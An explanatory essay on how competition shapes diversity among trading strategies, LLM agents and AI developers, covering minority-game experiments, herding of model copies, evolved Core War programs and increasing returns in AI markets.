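They then let the strategies reinvest their profits. On average, most starting mixes moved towards an equilibrium of 43 per cent noise traders, 34 per cent value investors and 23 per cent trend followers. All three earned 2.05 per cent a year there, about the same as simply holding the stock. Near this equilibrium, giving a strategy one more percentage point of the wealth changed returns by roughly these numbers of percentage points:

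| Strategy whose return changes | More noise traders | More value investors | More trend followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise traders | −0.009 | +0.009 | +0.008 |
| Value investors | +0.27 | −0.11 | +0.22 |
| Trend followers | +0.11 | +0.15 | −0.19 |

As each strategy grew, its own return fell and the returns of the other two rose. Scholl and colleagues explain that almost no easy profits remain at the equilibrium, so an excess of any one strategy creates mispricing that the others can exploit.

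How the strategies affected one another depended on their shares of the wealth. When value investors held 55 per cent, adding trend followers reduced the value investors' returns, while adding value investors increased the trend followers' returns, so trend followers acted as predators and value investors as their prey. When trend followers held 80 per cent, each of the three strategies exploited one of the others and was exploited by the third.

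The pull towards the equilibrium was also weak. Individual runs wandered widely, mostly because of luck, and after 200 simulated years they often deviated from the equilibrium mix by more than 20 per cent. The researchers estimate that investors would need about 400 years to confirm that one strategy's return, relative to its risk, was 20 per cent better than the stock market's. From some starting mixes dominated by noise traders, the average path led towards the loss of at least one strategy.

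A later paper, *Towards Evology* (Vie, Scholl and colleagues, 2022), found a more lopsided result when it simulated funds using the same three types of strategy. It tested 500 starting mixes, running each ten times for 150 simulated years. From most starting mixes, value investors ended with about 70 per cent of the wealth and noise traders with 5 to 20 per cent. But when trend followers started with a large enough share, they drove out the others early. Starting shares therefore decided which strategies survived, much as in founder control, but only in part of the range of starting mixes.

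When a fund went bankrupt in this model, the wealthiest fund split to fill its place. This rule may have made the loss of a strategy permanent, because a strategy that had disappeared had no way to return. The two simulations also produced different typical mixes of strategies, which suggests that the mix depends on modelling details. *Towards Evology* (Vié and Farmer, 2023) used a version with 21 stocks and more kinds of investor, and found that prices still depended heavily on the random behaviour assigned to retail investors.

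### El Farol and the minority game

In 1994 the economist Brian Arthur described a simpler crowding problem, based on a bar in Santa Fe called El Farol. The bar is pleasant unless more than about 60 per cent of its potential customers come. Each person decides separately whether to go, knowing only how many came in past weeks. Any forecast that everyone shares turns out wrong. If 100 people all expect an attendance of 40, they all go and the bar is packed, and if they all expect 90, they stay home and it is empty. In simulations where people used various forecasting rules and judged them by their results, attendance fluctuated around 60 per cent.

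*An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* points out that if the bar's capacity is half the number of players, the problem becomes the minority game. An odd number of players each choose one of two sides, and the smaller side wins. If 60 of 101 players choose side A, the other 41 win. A round can have at most 50 winners, and if everyone flips a coin, the average is between 46 and 47. If 30 players follow the same rule while the other 71 flip coins, the 30 win fewer than one round in 5,000, because their side is nearly always the larger one. The coin-flippers win about half the time.

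Farmer notes that a trader profits both by differing from others at the moment of trading and by anticipating what they will do next, but the minority game includes only the first.

### Language models at the bar

*Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (Takata, Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) placed 20 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o on a grid with a bar in the middle. The bar became uncomfortable once 12 agents were inside. The prompt gave the agents no goal and did not mention this limit. Agents inside learned only whether the bar was comfortable. Every agent could send messages to others nearby and kept its own short memory between steps.

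In all ten runs of 1,000 steps, attendance settled slightly above the limit. Agents inside the bar responded to crowding, choosing to stay put 76.5 per cent of the time when it was comfortable and 42.4 per cent when it was not. The agents came to behave differently, although they all ran on the same model. Some stayed outside until the end, and one repeatedly left to make room for others. Different memories and positions can therefore create some variety among copies of a model, but here there was not enough variety to keep the bar comfortable.

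Takata and colleagues describe this behaviour as human-like but did not run the experiment with people. Unlike Arthur's bar-goers, the agents could talk to each other, and some of their messages invited others to join them. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* tested groups of only three or four agents. *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) reports that those groups coordinated worse than agents choosing at random with suitable odds, and that larger models overloaded the bar more often. However, the larger models also had different prompts and settings, so size may not be the cause.

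### A stronger model and its copies

Chong and colleagues tested directly whether a better model keeps its advantage when many competitors use it. Eleven agents played the minority game, some running Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Each agent saw the winning sides of the last three rounds, its own recent choices and its score. It did not know which models the others used. Winners gained one point and losers lost one. The researchers ran each mix one to three times for 100 rounds and counted the last 50:

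| Agents running the stronger model | Their average score per round | Average score of the weaker agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | −0.26 |
| 1 | −0.13 | −0.25 |
| 2 | −0.26 | −0.24 |
| 3 | −0.27 | −0.24 |
| 6 | −0.46 | −0.13 |
| 11 | −0.40 | – |

Eleven players flipping coins would lose about 0.25 points per round on average. The weaker agents on their own did about as well, while 11 copies of the stronger model did clearly worse.

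Chong and colleagues explain the reversal with a simple model. Suppose each weaker agent chooses the side its group favours with probability ½ + ε, and each stronger agent chooses the opposite side with probability q. The stronger model loses its advantage when its share of the population reaches

f* = 2ε/(2ε + 2q − 1)

If ε is 0.1 and q is 0.8, the threshold is 25 per cent. Suppose 20 of 100 agents run the stronger model. Of the 80 weaker agents, 48 choose side A and 32 choose side B. Of the 20 stronger agents, 4 choose A and 16 choose B. Side B wins because it is the smaller side, with 48 agents. With 30 stronger agents, side B has 52 and loses. If the stronger model always chose the opposite side (q = 1), the threshold would fall to about 17 per cent, so a more reliable model becomes overcrowded at a smaller share of agents.

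This assumes that the stronger agents ignore one another. If they instead split well between the two sides, they would keep a shrinking advantage. For six stronger agents, the model predicts a lead of 0.36 points if they split perfectly and a deficit of 0.30 if they herd. The measured deficit was 0.33.

The experiment was small, and the advantage of a single stronger agent was within the margin of error. Six of 11 agents are a majority whichever side they favour, so the reversal shows that they tended to act alike, not that they had correctly predicted the others' choices. The weaker agents were also copies of one model, but their choices were almost uncorrelated, so sharing a model did not cause herding by itself. The stronger model responded more consistently to the same history, which made its copies' choices more alike.

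The researchers also gave each agent a private random number to help it differ from the others. This made the stronger agents less alike in two of the three mixes that contained several stronger agents, but it did not restore their advantage. The weaker agents mentioned the number in 88 per cent of their explanations, but only 52 per cent of their choices matched the obvious rule of choosing A when the number was below one half.

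### Different models, the same news

Even models from different companies can act alike. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and averaged each model's five responses to each scenario. They subtracted the part of each response that the gap between price and true value could explain, then compared what remained across all 21 pairs of models. The more capable a pair was on general tests, the more closely its remaining behaviour matched. Whether the two models came from the same company made no significant difference.

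Similarity limits the benefit of using many models. If σ² is the variance of one model's remaining behaviour and ρ is the average correlation between models, the average of N models has a variance of

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Only the first term shrinks as N grows. Ross and colleagues estimated σ² at 0.021 and the second term at 0.010, so even a very large group of such models would reduce this variance only about as much as two independent ones. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a stronger case from a prediction market, where ten forecasting models were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

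The link with capability is less certain than the statistics suggest. Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs are not independent evidence. Weaker models may also match less closely because their answers are more erratic. Some of the shared behaviour could be a sensible response to other information in the scenarios, such as price trends or analysts' views.

Ross and colleagues then simulated a market in which language models traded alongside noise traders. The true value of the asset started at 100, jumped to 120 and later fell to 90. Each market used only one model: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. When the models had accurate information, prices followed the true value more closely as models replaced more of the noise traders. It helped that the models acted alike, because they all pushed the price in the right direction.

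The researchers next showed every agent eight comments in each round, all saying the displayed value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. When only language models traded, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times its level in a market of noise traders alone. The share of trades that moved the price in the right direction fell from 100 per cent with neutral comments to 68 per cent for Gemini, 54 per cent for Haiku and 42 per cent for Sonnet.

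This experiment shows that shared misinformation can make similarity between traders dangerous, but not that more capable models make markets riskier in general. It compared only three models, so other differences between them could explain the ranking. It also did not mix models within a market, although a mixture would have read the same false comments. The danger also exists outside simulations. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that some language-model agents already trade real money. It also describes a test in which 69 per cent of fake news items reached a trading agent's decision and 26.7 per cent changed its trade.

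### Whether rarity still pays

Being rare was still an advantage in the minority-game experiment. When six agents ran the stronger model, the five weaker agents lost only half as much per round as they did in a population made up only of weaker agents. If firms switched to whichever model was scoring better, the stronger model would spread while it was rare and decline once it became common, so both could persist. This would be negative frequency dependence, but Chong and colleagues kept the mix fixed in each run and did not test it.

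But agents that reason alike have difficulty making rare choices. An agent may have good reason to expect the crowd to choose A, and so choose B, but if most of the others reason the same way, B becomes the majority choice. This can happen without imitation, as in the minority game, where agents could not see each other's current choices.

The available comparison suggests that copies of a language model are less likely than people to make different choices when the situation rewards it. Chong and colleagues cite experiments in which each of 16 language models played two-player games against a copy of itself. When the game rewarded different choices, the copies chose the same option 27 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for people. Two copies may differ only in their instructions, memory and random variation, while two people already differ in background and experience. The games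 had only two players, so they do not establish that language models would herd more than professional traders in a real market.

Firms could make their agents differ by giving them private data or separate strategies. One developer's model could then run a value fund, a trend-following fund and many others, so a market could have diverse strategies while depending on a single developer. Ross and colleagues also point out that each firm has a reason to choose the most capable model, even if the market would benefit from more variety.

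Crowding hurts an agent only when its success depends on acting differently from its competitors. A translation is just as accurate when a rival firm uses the same model, so crowding of this kind would do little to divide demand for most AI products.

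## Specialization and arms races among learning programs

In the minority game, copies of the stronger model lost their advantage because they kept making the same choices, and they could not improve through practice. Programs that learn by competing might each specialize in what they win at, or they might all converge on the same strong strategy. Researchers have seen both outcomes, and the rules of the contest seem to explain much of which one occurs.

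### Specialists from identical learners

Li (*Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations*, 2026) started with eight identical programs that competed to make forecasts. Nothing in the scoring rewarded a program for differing from the others, yet they specialized. The forecasts covered cryptocurrency prices, commodity prices, weather, sunlight, taxi traffic and air quality. Li divided each field into four conditions (six for traffic), such as rising, falling, sideways and volatile cryptocurrency markets. The programs could choose from five forecasting methods in each field.

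In each of 500 rounds, all eight programs face the same condition, and each picks a method according to its own past success in that condition. Only the program with the best result learns from the round. Its confidence in the method it used rises, as does its "affinity" for that condition. A program's affinities always add up to 1, so its affinities for the other conditions fall.

At first, a program has a 20 per cent chance of picking any given method. Under Li's updating rule, one lucky win raises its chance of picking the same method again in that condition to about 33 per cent, and a second win raises it to 43 per cent. If the method suits the condition, the program becomes more likely to win there again, while the other seven programs have learned nothing.

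Li measured specialization with an index:

specialization = 1 − H/ln(R), where H = −Σ aᵣ ln(aᵣ)

Here aᵣ is a program's affinity for condition r, and R is the number of conditions. The index is 0 if the affinities are equal and 1 if a single condition has all the affinity. In some runs, Li also gave each program a bonus of up to 30 per cent on its score in its favourite condition. The last column below translates each average into the affinity a program would have for its favourite of four conditions, if the other three were equal:

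| Rule | Average index | Equivalent affinity for the favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Programs choose methods at random | 0.13 | 53 per cent |
| Only the winner learns, no bonus | 0.33 | 70 per cent |
| Only the winner learns, with bonus | 0.75 | 92 per cent |

Li concludes that competition causes specialization and that the bonus only speeds it up. The result without the bonus supports some effect of competition. But every run stopped after 500 rounds, so the experiment could not show whether programs without the bonus would eventually have specialized as strongly as those with it.

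### How much the rules built in

Under the winner-only rule, a losing program cannot copy the winner or learn from its own mistakes, which removes the most obvious reason for programs to become similar. Li argues that the rule must be this strict because softer competition would let programs hedge across conditions, but did not test rules that reward several programs at once.

The separate conditions also matter, since the specialization index fell below 0.10 when there was only one. Li defined the conditions in advance and chose methods that suit different ones. In the cryptocurrency example, the method that scores 0.90 in a rising market scores only 0.30 in a sideways one, where another method scores 0.90.

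However, the programs face no trade-off. Each keeps a separate record for every condition, so one program could learn the best method for all of them. It fails to do so only because others won the early rounds and got the practice. This resembles founder control within each condition more than an advantage for rare types. Nothing in the design would protect the specialists from a generalist that arrived fully trained. Li argues mathematically that programs gain by moving to less crowded conditions, but in the algorithm all eight programs compete in every round, so none can move.

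The index measures each program separately, so eight programs that all specialized in rising markets would score as highly as eight with different specialities. A better sign of variety is that, on average, 87 per cent of the available methods had at least one program that relied on them substantially.

The mixed populations forecast 26.5 per cent better than populations in which every program always used the single best method. But Li did not compare the mixed populations with a single program that switches methods as conditions change, which might do just as well. Three standard methods for training groups of programs produced much less specialization, with an average index of 0.17. Li did not tune these training methods, and two of them have identical scores in all four fields tested, which is surprising for different algorithms.

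### The spinning top

When programs play against each other, cyclic dominance can keep several strategies in use. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, proposed that this happens mostly at average skill levels. They pictured a game's strategies as a spinning top, with skill as the height and the amount of cycling as the width. Average players have many styles that beat one another in circles. Among the strongest players, skill decides most games, and few distinct styles remain.

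To measure the width, they find the mix of strategies that no opponent can beat on average, set those strategies aside as the top group, and repeat the process with the rest. Suppose a game has five strategies: rock, paper, scissors, a bomb that beats everything else and a dud that loses to everything else. The first group contains only the bomb, the second contains rock, paper and scissors, and the third contains only the dud. The group sizes are 1, 3 and 1, so the game is widest in the middle, like a spinning top.

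Czarnecki and colleagues also proved that long games contain enormous cycles. Two players can use their early moves to signal which strategy each is following, then win or lose on purpose according to a table agreed in advance. This makes any pattern of wins and losses possible, including a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies in Go. But players that lose on purpose are weak, so the proof does not establish that cycles shrink among strong players.

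The evidence for that comes from experiments on nine games, including Connect Four and StarCraft II. For most games, the researchers created about 1,000 programs of varying strength, and the groups were largest at middling skill. They also simulated training by repeatedly replacing the oldest member of a population with a program that beat the population on average. Small populations went round in cycles, but almost all those above a critical size reached the best strategies. Variety therefore helped programs improve, but the strategies they ended up with were less varied.

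Later researchers found the same shape in human play. Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, analysed more than a billion online games because the original study had used only artificial players. Cycles were most common at middling ratings of roughly 1300 to 1700, where most players were, and became rarer towards the top. Sanjaya and colleagues suggest that cycles make it harder for players at those middling ratings to improve. The overlap alone cannot establish this, since most players would be near the middle anyway. *JiangJun* (2023) reports a similar pattern in over 10,000 games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

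However, ratings can be misleading. The Elo system, which many games use to rate players, assumes that differences in skill add up. If A beats B 75 per cent of the time and B beats C 75 per cent of the time, Elo implies that A beats C 90 per cent of the time. But A could beat C only 60 per cent of the time and still be the best player. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, proved that Elo can fail to recover the order of skill even in some simple games without cycles. Ratings that don't match the results are therefore weak evidence that no competitor is best overall.

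Some contests don't narrow at the top. In Blotto, players divide a fixed number of soldiers among several battlefields, and whoever wins more battlefields wins the game. With six soldiers and three battlefields, the division 3-2-1 loses to 1-3-2, which loses to 2-1-3, which loses to 3-2-1. Czarnecki and colleagues found that the groups in Blotto grew with skill, because stronger players have to mix more divisions to stay unpredictable. As AI systems improve, cycles will protect variety less if competition between the systems is more like Go, but could protect it more if competition is more like Blotto.

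### Evolving fighters in Core War

Core War is a programming game from 1984 in which small programs, called warriors, share a computer's memory and try to make each other crash. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini to evolve warriors. In each round, the model repeatedly modified warriors to compete against the earlier champions until the search produced a new champion. That champion joined the opponents for the next round.

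Training against a single opponent produced narrow specialists. Kumar and colleagues evolved one warrior against each of 294 human-written ones. Together, the evolved warriors beat or tied with 96 per cent of the human ones, but the average evolved warrior beat or tied with only 28 per cent. With more rounds and more opponents, warriors became better all-rounders.

Across 96 runs with different starting warriors, the champions also grew more alike in their results against a fixed set of human-written warriors. The runs had no contact with each other, so copying cannot explain the similarity. The champions' code stayed as varied as before, and Kumar and colleagues compare this combination of similar behaviour and different code to the separate evolution of eyes in mammals and insects. The convergence was weak and visible only in the combined data. Some of it could also come from higher win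 rates, which make results match more often by chance. Two unrelated warriors that each beat 80 per cent of opponents would get the same result against 68 per cent of them, compared with 50 per cent if each beat half.

The language model may also have contributed, since every run used the same one to write the changes. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) asked language models to modify simple programs 300 times in a row and accepted every valid change, so competition played no part. In 87 per cent of these chains, more than 93 per cent of the changes returned to a program structure that had already appeared. Random changes did not produce comparable repetition. The Core War code stayed varied, which counts against this explanation, but Kumar and colleagues compared the code as text, which can differ even when the structure is the same. Repeating the Core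 War experiment with several language models, or with random changes, would help show whether the model contributed.

Keeping old opponents also made cycles less common. When each new warrior faced up to ten previous champions instead of only the latest, the number of rock-paper-scissors triplets fell by 77 per cent. In the fluctuating form of the Red Queen, old types can make a comeback, and an archive of past champions prevents this.

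A similar archive helped in a simulated capture-the-flag contest. In *Beyond Static Evaluation*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) added each new champion to the set of opponents, and the resulting strategies won 74 per cent of games against familiar opponents and 62 per cent against new ones. A competing system that didn't add its champions won 78 per cent against familiar opponents and 34 per cent against new ones. The archive may not account for the whole difference, because the researchers also tested candidates more thoroughly and weighted the hardest opponent more heavily.

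Competition does not always start an arms race. *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game* (2026) describes a trial with two teams of language-model agents, in which one team's written rules evolved and the other's stayed fixed. The researchers scored each team only on its own results. The evolving team's score rose from 0.48 to 0.60 in seven generations and then levelled off, while the other team's stayed between 0.65 and 0.73. The evolving team gained nothing by harming its rival, so the trial produced no arms race. AI developers likewise have less reason to work against each other when they can grow by finding new customers than when they can grow only by taking customers from rivals.

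### When a loser can copy the winner

In an open market, a losing competitor can imitate the winner. If every loser in Li's experiment copied the winner's knowledge after each round, all eight programs would start the next round with the same knowledge. Luck would then decide who won, and the specialization index should fall to about the level expected from random choice.

In *Evolutionary Ecology of Words*, Suzuki and Arita (2025) built copying into the rules of their simulation. Each agent carried the name of an animal and wandered around a grid. When two agents met, a language model decided which animal was stronger, and the loser took the winner's name. Occasionally, an agent's name changed to that of a similar animal. In ten trials with 80 agents on a grid of 256 squares, one species repeatedly came to make up most of the population. In a longer trial with 200 agents on 8,100 squares,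 many species coexisted, and the most common one usually made up 20 to 40 per cent of the population, although its share reached 60 per cent near the end.

The larger grid was much emptier, so agents met less often and names spread more slowly, while new ones kept appearing. This fits the theory that local interaction protects variety. But the researchers ran only one such trial and changed the number of agents, the space and the trial's length together, so they could not tell which change mattered.

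A rival that can see a winning program may still fail to learn from it. In *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025), language models wrote programs that fought over 15 rounds, and could revise their code between rounds. Models could normally see the results but not their rival's code, but in one test the researchers let three models read it. The strongest, GPT-5, increased its share of rounds won by 7.8 percentage points to 74.6 per cent, and the weakest, Gemini 2.5 Pro, fell by 5.5 points to 22.7 per cent. GPT-5 looked at its rival's code in only 13 per cent of rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 looked in 99 per cent and did slightly worse than it had without access. Models have since become much better at programming, so they might now gain more from reading a rival's code.

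In one of the arenas, Yang and colleagues also compared programs that the same model had written in ten separate tournaments against the same opponent. The programs generally became less alike with every round. But the comparison covered only the code's text, and the Core War experiment suggests that programs with different code can behave similarly.

Researchers can test how a rule affects diversity in a designed arena by changing only that rule, but the results don't show which rule a real market follows. Developers can probably imitate a rival's visible features faster than the experience behind them, so real competition lies between Li's frozen losers and Suzuki and Arita's instant copying. Researchers could study cases in between by letting each loser in Li's experiment copy the winner with a set probability, then raising that probability until the specialists disappear.

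## Increasing returns in technology markets and AI development

In Li's experiment, the programs that won early kept winning because only winners got practice. A leading product can have a similar advantage in a market when it becomes more attractive or cheaper as its use grows, which economists call increasing returns. This is positive frequency dependence, the reverse of the crowding that reduces a trading strategy's profits as it becomes popular.

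Being ahead can bring several advantages. With a network effect, each user benefits when others use the same product. A railway, for example, can run trains onto a neighbour's line only if both have the same gauge, the distance between the rails. Large fixed costs favour big suppliers, which can spread them over more customers. If a product costs $2 billion to develop, a firm with 200 million customers has to recover $10 from each, while a firm with 20 million has to recover $100. Learning by use improves a technology as people gain experience with it, as when aircraft designers learn from planes already in service. Switching costs are what a customer loses by changing supplier. They help a leader keep its customers but do not attract new ones.

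### Arthur's model of adoption

Brian Arthur, the economist behind the El Farol problem, showed how these advantages can turn early luck into a lasting monopoly. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, analysed a market in which each technology improves as more people adopt it. In the simplest version, buyers arrive one at a time in random order, choose product A or B, and never change their minds. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B. With the numbers that Puffert, in *Path dependence*, reproduces, the payoffs are

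buyers who prefer A: 10 + 0.1a from A, 8 + 0.1b from B

buyers who prefer B: 8 + 0.1a from A, 10 + 0.1b from B

where a and b are the numbers who have already adopted each product. The first buyers follow their own taste. But once B leads by more than 20 adopters, its popularity is worth more than the 2 units by which some buyers prefer A. Both kinds of buyer then choose B, every sale increases its lead, and A never gains another customer. The market is locked.

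Before that point, each new buyer is equally likely to raise or lower B's lead. On average, 441 buyers (21 × 21) choose before one product gets 21 ahead. Either can win, but early luck matters, because a product that is 10 adopters ahead already has a 74 per cent chance of winning. A product is also more likely to win if its supporters are more loyal. If A's supporters preferred it by 4 units and B's supporters preferred B by 2, B would need a lead of 41 to win over everyone, while A would need a lead of 21. A would then win about 66 per cent of the time.

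The result is close to founder control, except that chance decides which product gets established. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), an earlier version of the paper, compares it with the opposite case. If each adopter made a product less attractive by 0.1, even A's supporters would choose B once A led by more than 20 adopters. Neither product could get more than 21 adopters ahead, and in a large market they would end up with nearly equal shares.

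Arthur also noted that two products can share a market if the benefits of popularity level off. Suppose each adopter adds 0.1 units of value to a product, but only up to the fifteenth adopter. Popularity is then worth at most 1.5 units, which is too little to override a preference worth 2 units, so each product keeps its supporters. Whether AI systems stay plural may likewise depend partly on whether the advantages of size keep growing or level off.

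Arthur's model assumes that nobody owns the technologies or promotes them. In one variation, every buyer gets 10 + 0.1a from A and 4 + 0.3b from B, where a and b are the numbers of earlier buyers of each. The first buyer therefore chooses A, and so does every later buyer. The ninety-first buyer gets 19 from A, but would have got 31 from B if everyone before had chosen B. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied that B's owner could offer discounts at first and raise the price later. In this example, discounts totalling about 63 units for the first 20 buyers would be enough, as long as A's owner did not discount A too. AI developers do own their models and can raise money to cover early losses, so chance should matter less among them than in Arthur's model.

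### Keyboards, railways and coal wagons

The best-known case of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. Christopher Sholes arranged the letters in the 1870s partly to stop an early typewriter from jamming. The economist Paul David argued that QWERTY won because typing schools happened to teach touch-typing on it first. Offices bought the machines that trained typists could use, which gave new typists a reason to learn the same layout. The Dvorak keyboard, introduced in the 1930s, gained only a small following, although experiments seemed to show it was much faster.

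Liebowitz and Margolis showed that those experiments were unreliable. They cited studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6 per cent at most, and argued that retraining typists would never pay for itself. Puffert accepts that switching would cost more than it gained, but notes that Liebowitz and Margolis did not address David's explanation of how QWERTY became dominant. He also cites an expert's estimate that QWERTY is about 10 per cent less efficient than the alternatives. The two sides disagree about whether the market settled on a bad layout, but both accept that one layout took over, which is more important for diversity.

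Increasing returns can preserve variety if they work only locally. New railways nearly always copied the gauge of the lines they connected to, so different regions settled on different gauges. North America had six in widespread use by the 1870s. When demand for long-distance transport grew, the continent quickly adopted a single standard. Long-distance links also destroyed diversity in the rock-paper-scissors simulations.

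A better alternative may not be enough to displace a dominant technology. British railways carried coal in small, outdated wagons until the mid-twentieth century. Puffert cites an estimate that modern, larger wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56 per cent. But many of the wagons belonged to the mines, whose rights the law protected, and the railways would have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone. Larger wagons replaced them only after the government had nationalized both the railways and the mines. Software users often have less need to switch together, and Liebowitz and Margolis found cases where better programs won markets easily.

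### Training costs and compute

AI models seem closer to such software than to railways. A chatbot does not usually give a user better answers when the user's friends use it too. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Private or Public*, note that research on network effects has mostly studied benefits that users bring to one another, and that language models also spread knowledge and innovation in other ways. If network effects are weak, the advantages of size must come mainly from costs, data, distribution and research.

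Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the AI developer Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure from July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. This spending is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* that Anthropic expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, about half of it before the end of 2030.

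These totals overstate the advantage of size because they include the cost of running models, which rises with use. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) separates training costs from running costs in a model of AI in organizations. Only the training cost per deployment falls as deployments increase.

Training costs still limit how many developers can survive. Suppose developers equally share a market that yields $30 billion a year in profit before training costs, and each must spend $8 billion on training. Three developers can cover their costs, but a fourth would reduce everyone's share to $7.5 billion. If the market doubled and training costs stayed the same, seven could cover them. *Power Couple?* (2026) reaches a similar result in a model of two competing developers, where only one remains if potential revenue is too low.

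So far, revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic has roughly kept pace with their compute spending. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that their combined annualized revenue more than quadrupled in 2025, then rose from $30 billion to $105 billion by August 2026. A smaller developer that wants to compete at the frontier has to pay similar training costs from much less revenue.

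OpenAI's early lead did not lock rivals out of the market. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to a reported $65 billion by the end of July 2026, when OpenAI's was a little over $40 billion. The gap is partly due to accounting. Anthropic counts the full value of some sales through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share, according to *OpenAI抢跑融资、Anthropic账单压顶*, a Chinese business report by 吕 (2026).

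Anthropic's lead may not be secure either. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's stock-market filing, Mowshowitz (2026) judges that Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter, partly because its models were weaker in practice. These reversals are stronger evidence that customers will move between leading developers than that a newcomer could join them.

### User data and existing products

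*AI and the Economy* (2026) describes a possible feedback loop in which more users generate more data, which improves the product and attracts still more users. It also describes an opposing force, in which affordable AI tools help small firms enter other markets.

How far the loop favours the leader depends on how much the extra data improves the product. Suppose a developer's model makes errors on 10 per cent of tasks after learning from 10,000 user corrections, and the error rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of corrections. A leader with ten times as many corrections would have an error rate of about 3.2 per cent, or 6.8 percentage points lower. If both developers then collected 100 times as much data, their error rates would be 1 and 0.3 per cent. Fewer customers would notice this gap of 0.7 points, even though the leader would still have ten times as much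 data.

Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that the text used in initial training gives no developer much of an advantage, because it comes mostly from the public internet. He thinks any lasting data advantage lies in records from particular deployments, such as logs of how a company's staff use a model. These records could protect a specialist in one industry as well as the overall market leader.

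Companies with popular products can also put their own AI in front of existing customers. Meta, for instance, introduced its Muse Spark model in 2026 through its own apps and a service for programmers. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) lists further advantages of owning a cloud platform, such as reserving scarce chips and giving developers free credits. But OpenAI and Anthropic, which both rely on cloud companies, grew quickly without an established software business of their own, so having existing customers has not been decisive.

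### Experience with one developer's model

Customers can also learn by using a technology. A company that builds an application on a model learns how the model fails, how to instruct it and how to test it. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses how this experience can keep the company from switching.

Their model has two periods. At first, only one developer's model is available. The developer sets a fee and decides how open to be, for example by publishing documents, tools or the model itself. In the second period, a rival offers an equally capable model. The customer's experience makes the first model cheaper to adapt, but the published material makes the rival's model cheaper to adapt. When the two developers offer the same terms in the second period, the customer stays if

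kQ ≥ η

Q is how much the customer used the first model, k is how much each unit of use lowers the later cost of adapting it, and η is the first developer's openness. The developer can keep the customer by disclosing less or by charging a lower fee to encourage use. With one set of values from the paper, the most profitable choices are:

| Strength of learning (k) | First-period fee | Openness (maximum 1.5) | First-period use | Customer's choice |
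|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3.1 | Switches |
| 0.20 | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.7 | Stays |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.29 | 5.1 | Stays |

When learning is weak, the developer charges a high fee, discloses everything and accepts that the customer will leave. With stronger learning, the developer discloses less to keep the customer. When learning is stronger still, the developer cuts the fee and can be fairly open, because heavy use builds enough experience to discourage switching. A developer that charges little and discloses a lot may therefore still be trying to lock customers in.

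Forcing the developer to be fully open would help the rival. But in the last row of the table, the developer could no longer keep the customer, so it would raise its fee to 2.5, and first-period use would fall from 5.1 to 3.1. Xu and colleagues find that this early loss can outweigh the later benefit of cheaper adaptation.

The model covers one customer choosing between equally good AI models, so it does not predict that one developer will dominate a market. A much better rival could overcome the advantage of experience. Experience that carries over between models makes customers harder to keep, and a customer that uses several models at once (multi-homing) can gain experience with each. Xu and colleagues suggest measuring the effect by giving teams different amounts of experience with a model and comparing their costs of adapting it to new tasks.

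### AI that speeds up AI research

A developer's models can also help build their successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter, on average, as they did from 2021 to 2025. How quickly the models improve is a better measure of progress, since progress may not speed up as much as code output.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes an 11-week study at Anthropic by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace, depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from other developers. Progress on less clearly defined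 work could be slower.

Whether this favours the leader depends on whether its rivals have the tools too. Suppose one developer is ahead by six months of progress at the old pace. If only its pace doubles, its lead after a year will equal 18 months of progress at the old pace. If its rival's pace doubles too, the lead stays the same size, but the rival can cover it in three months. Developers can use their best models for research before releasing them, which makes the first case more likely, but the second is more likely when competitors have similar models of their own.

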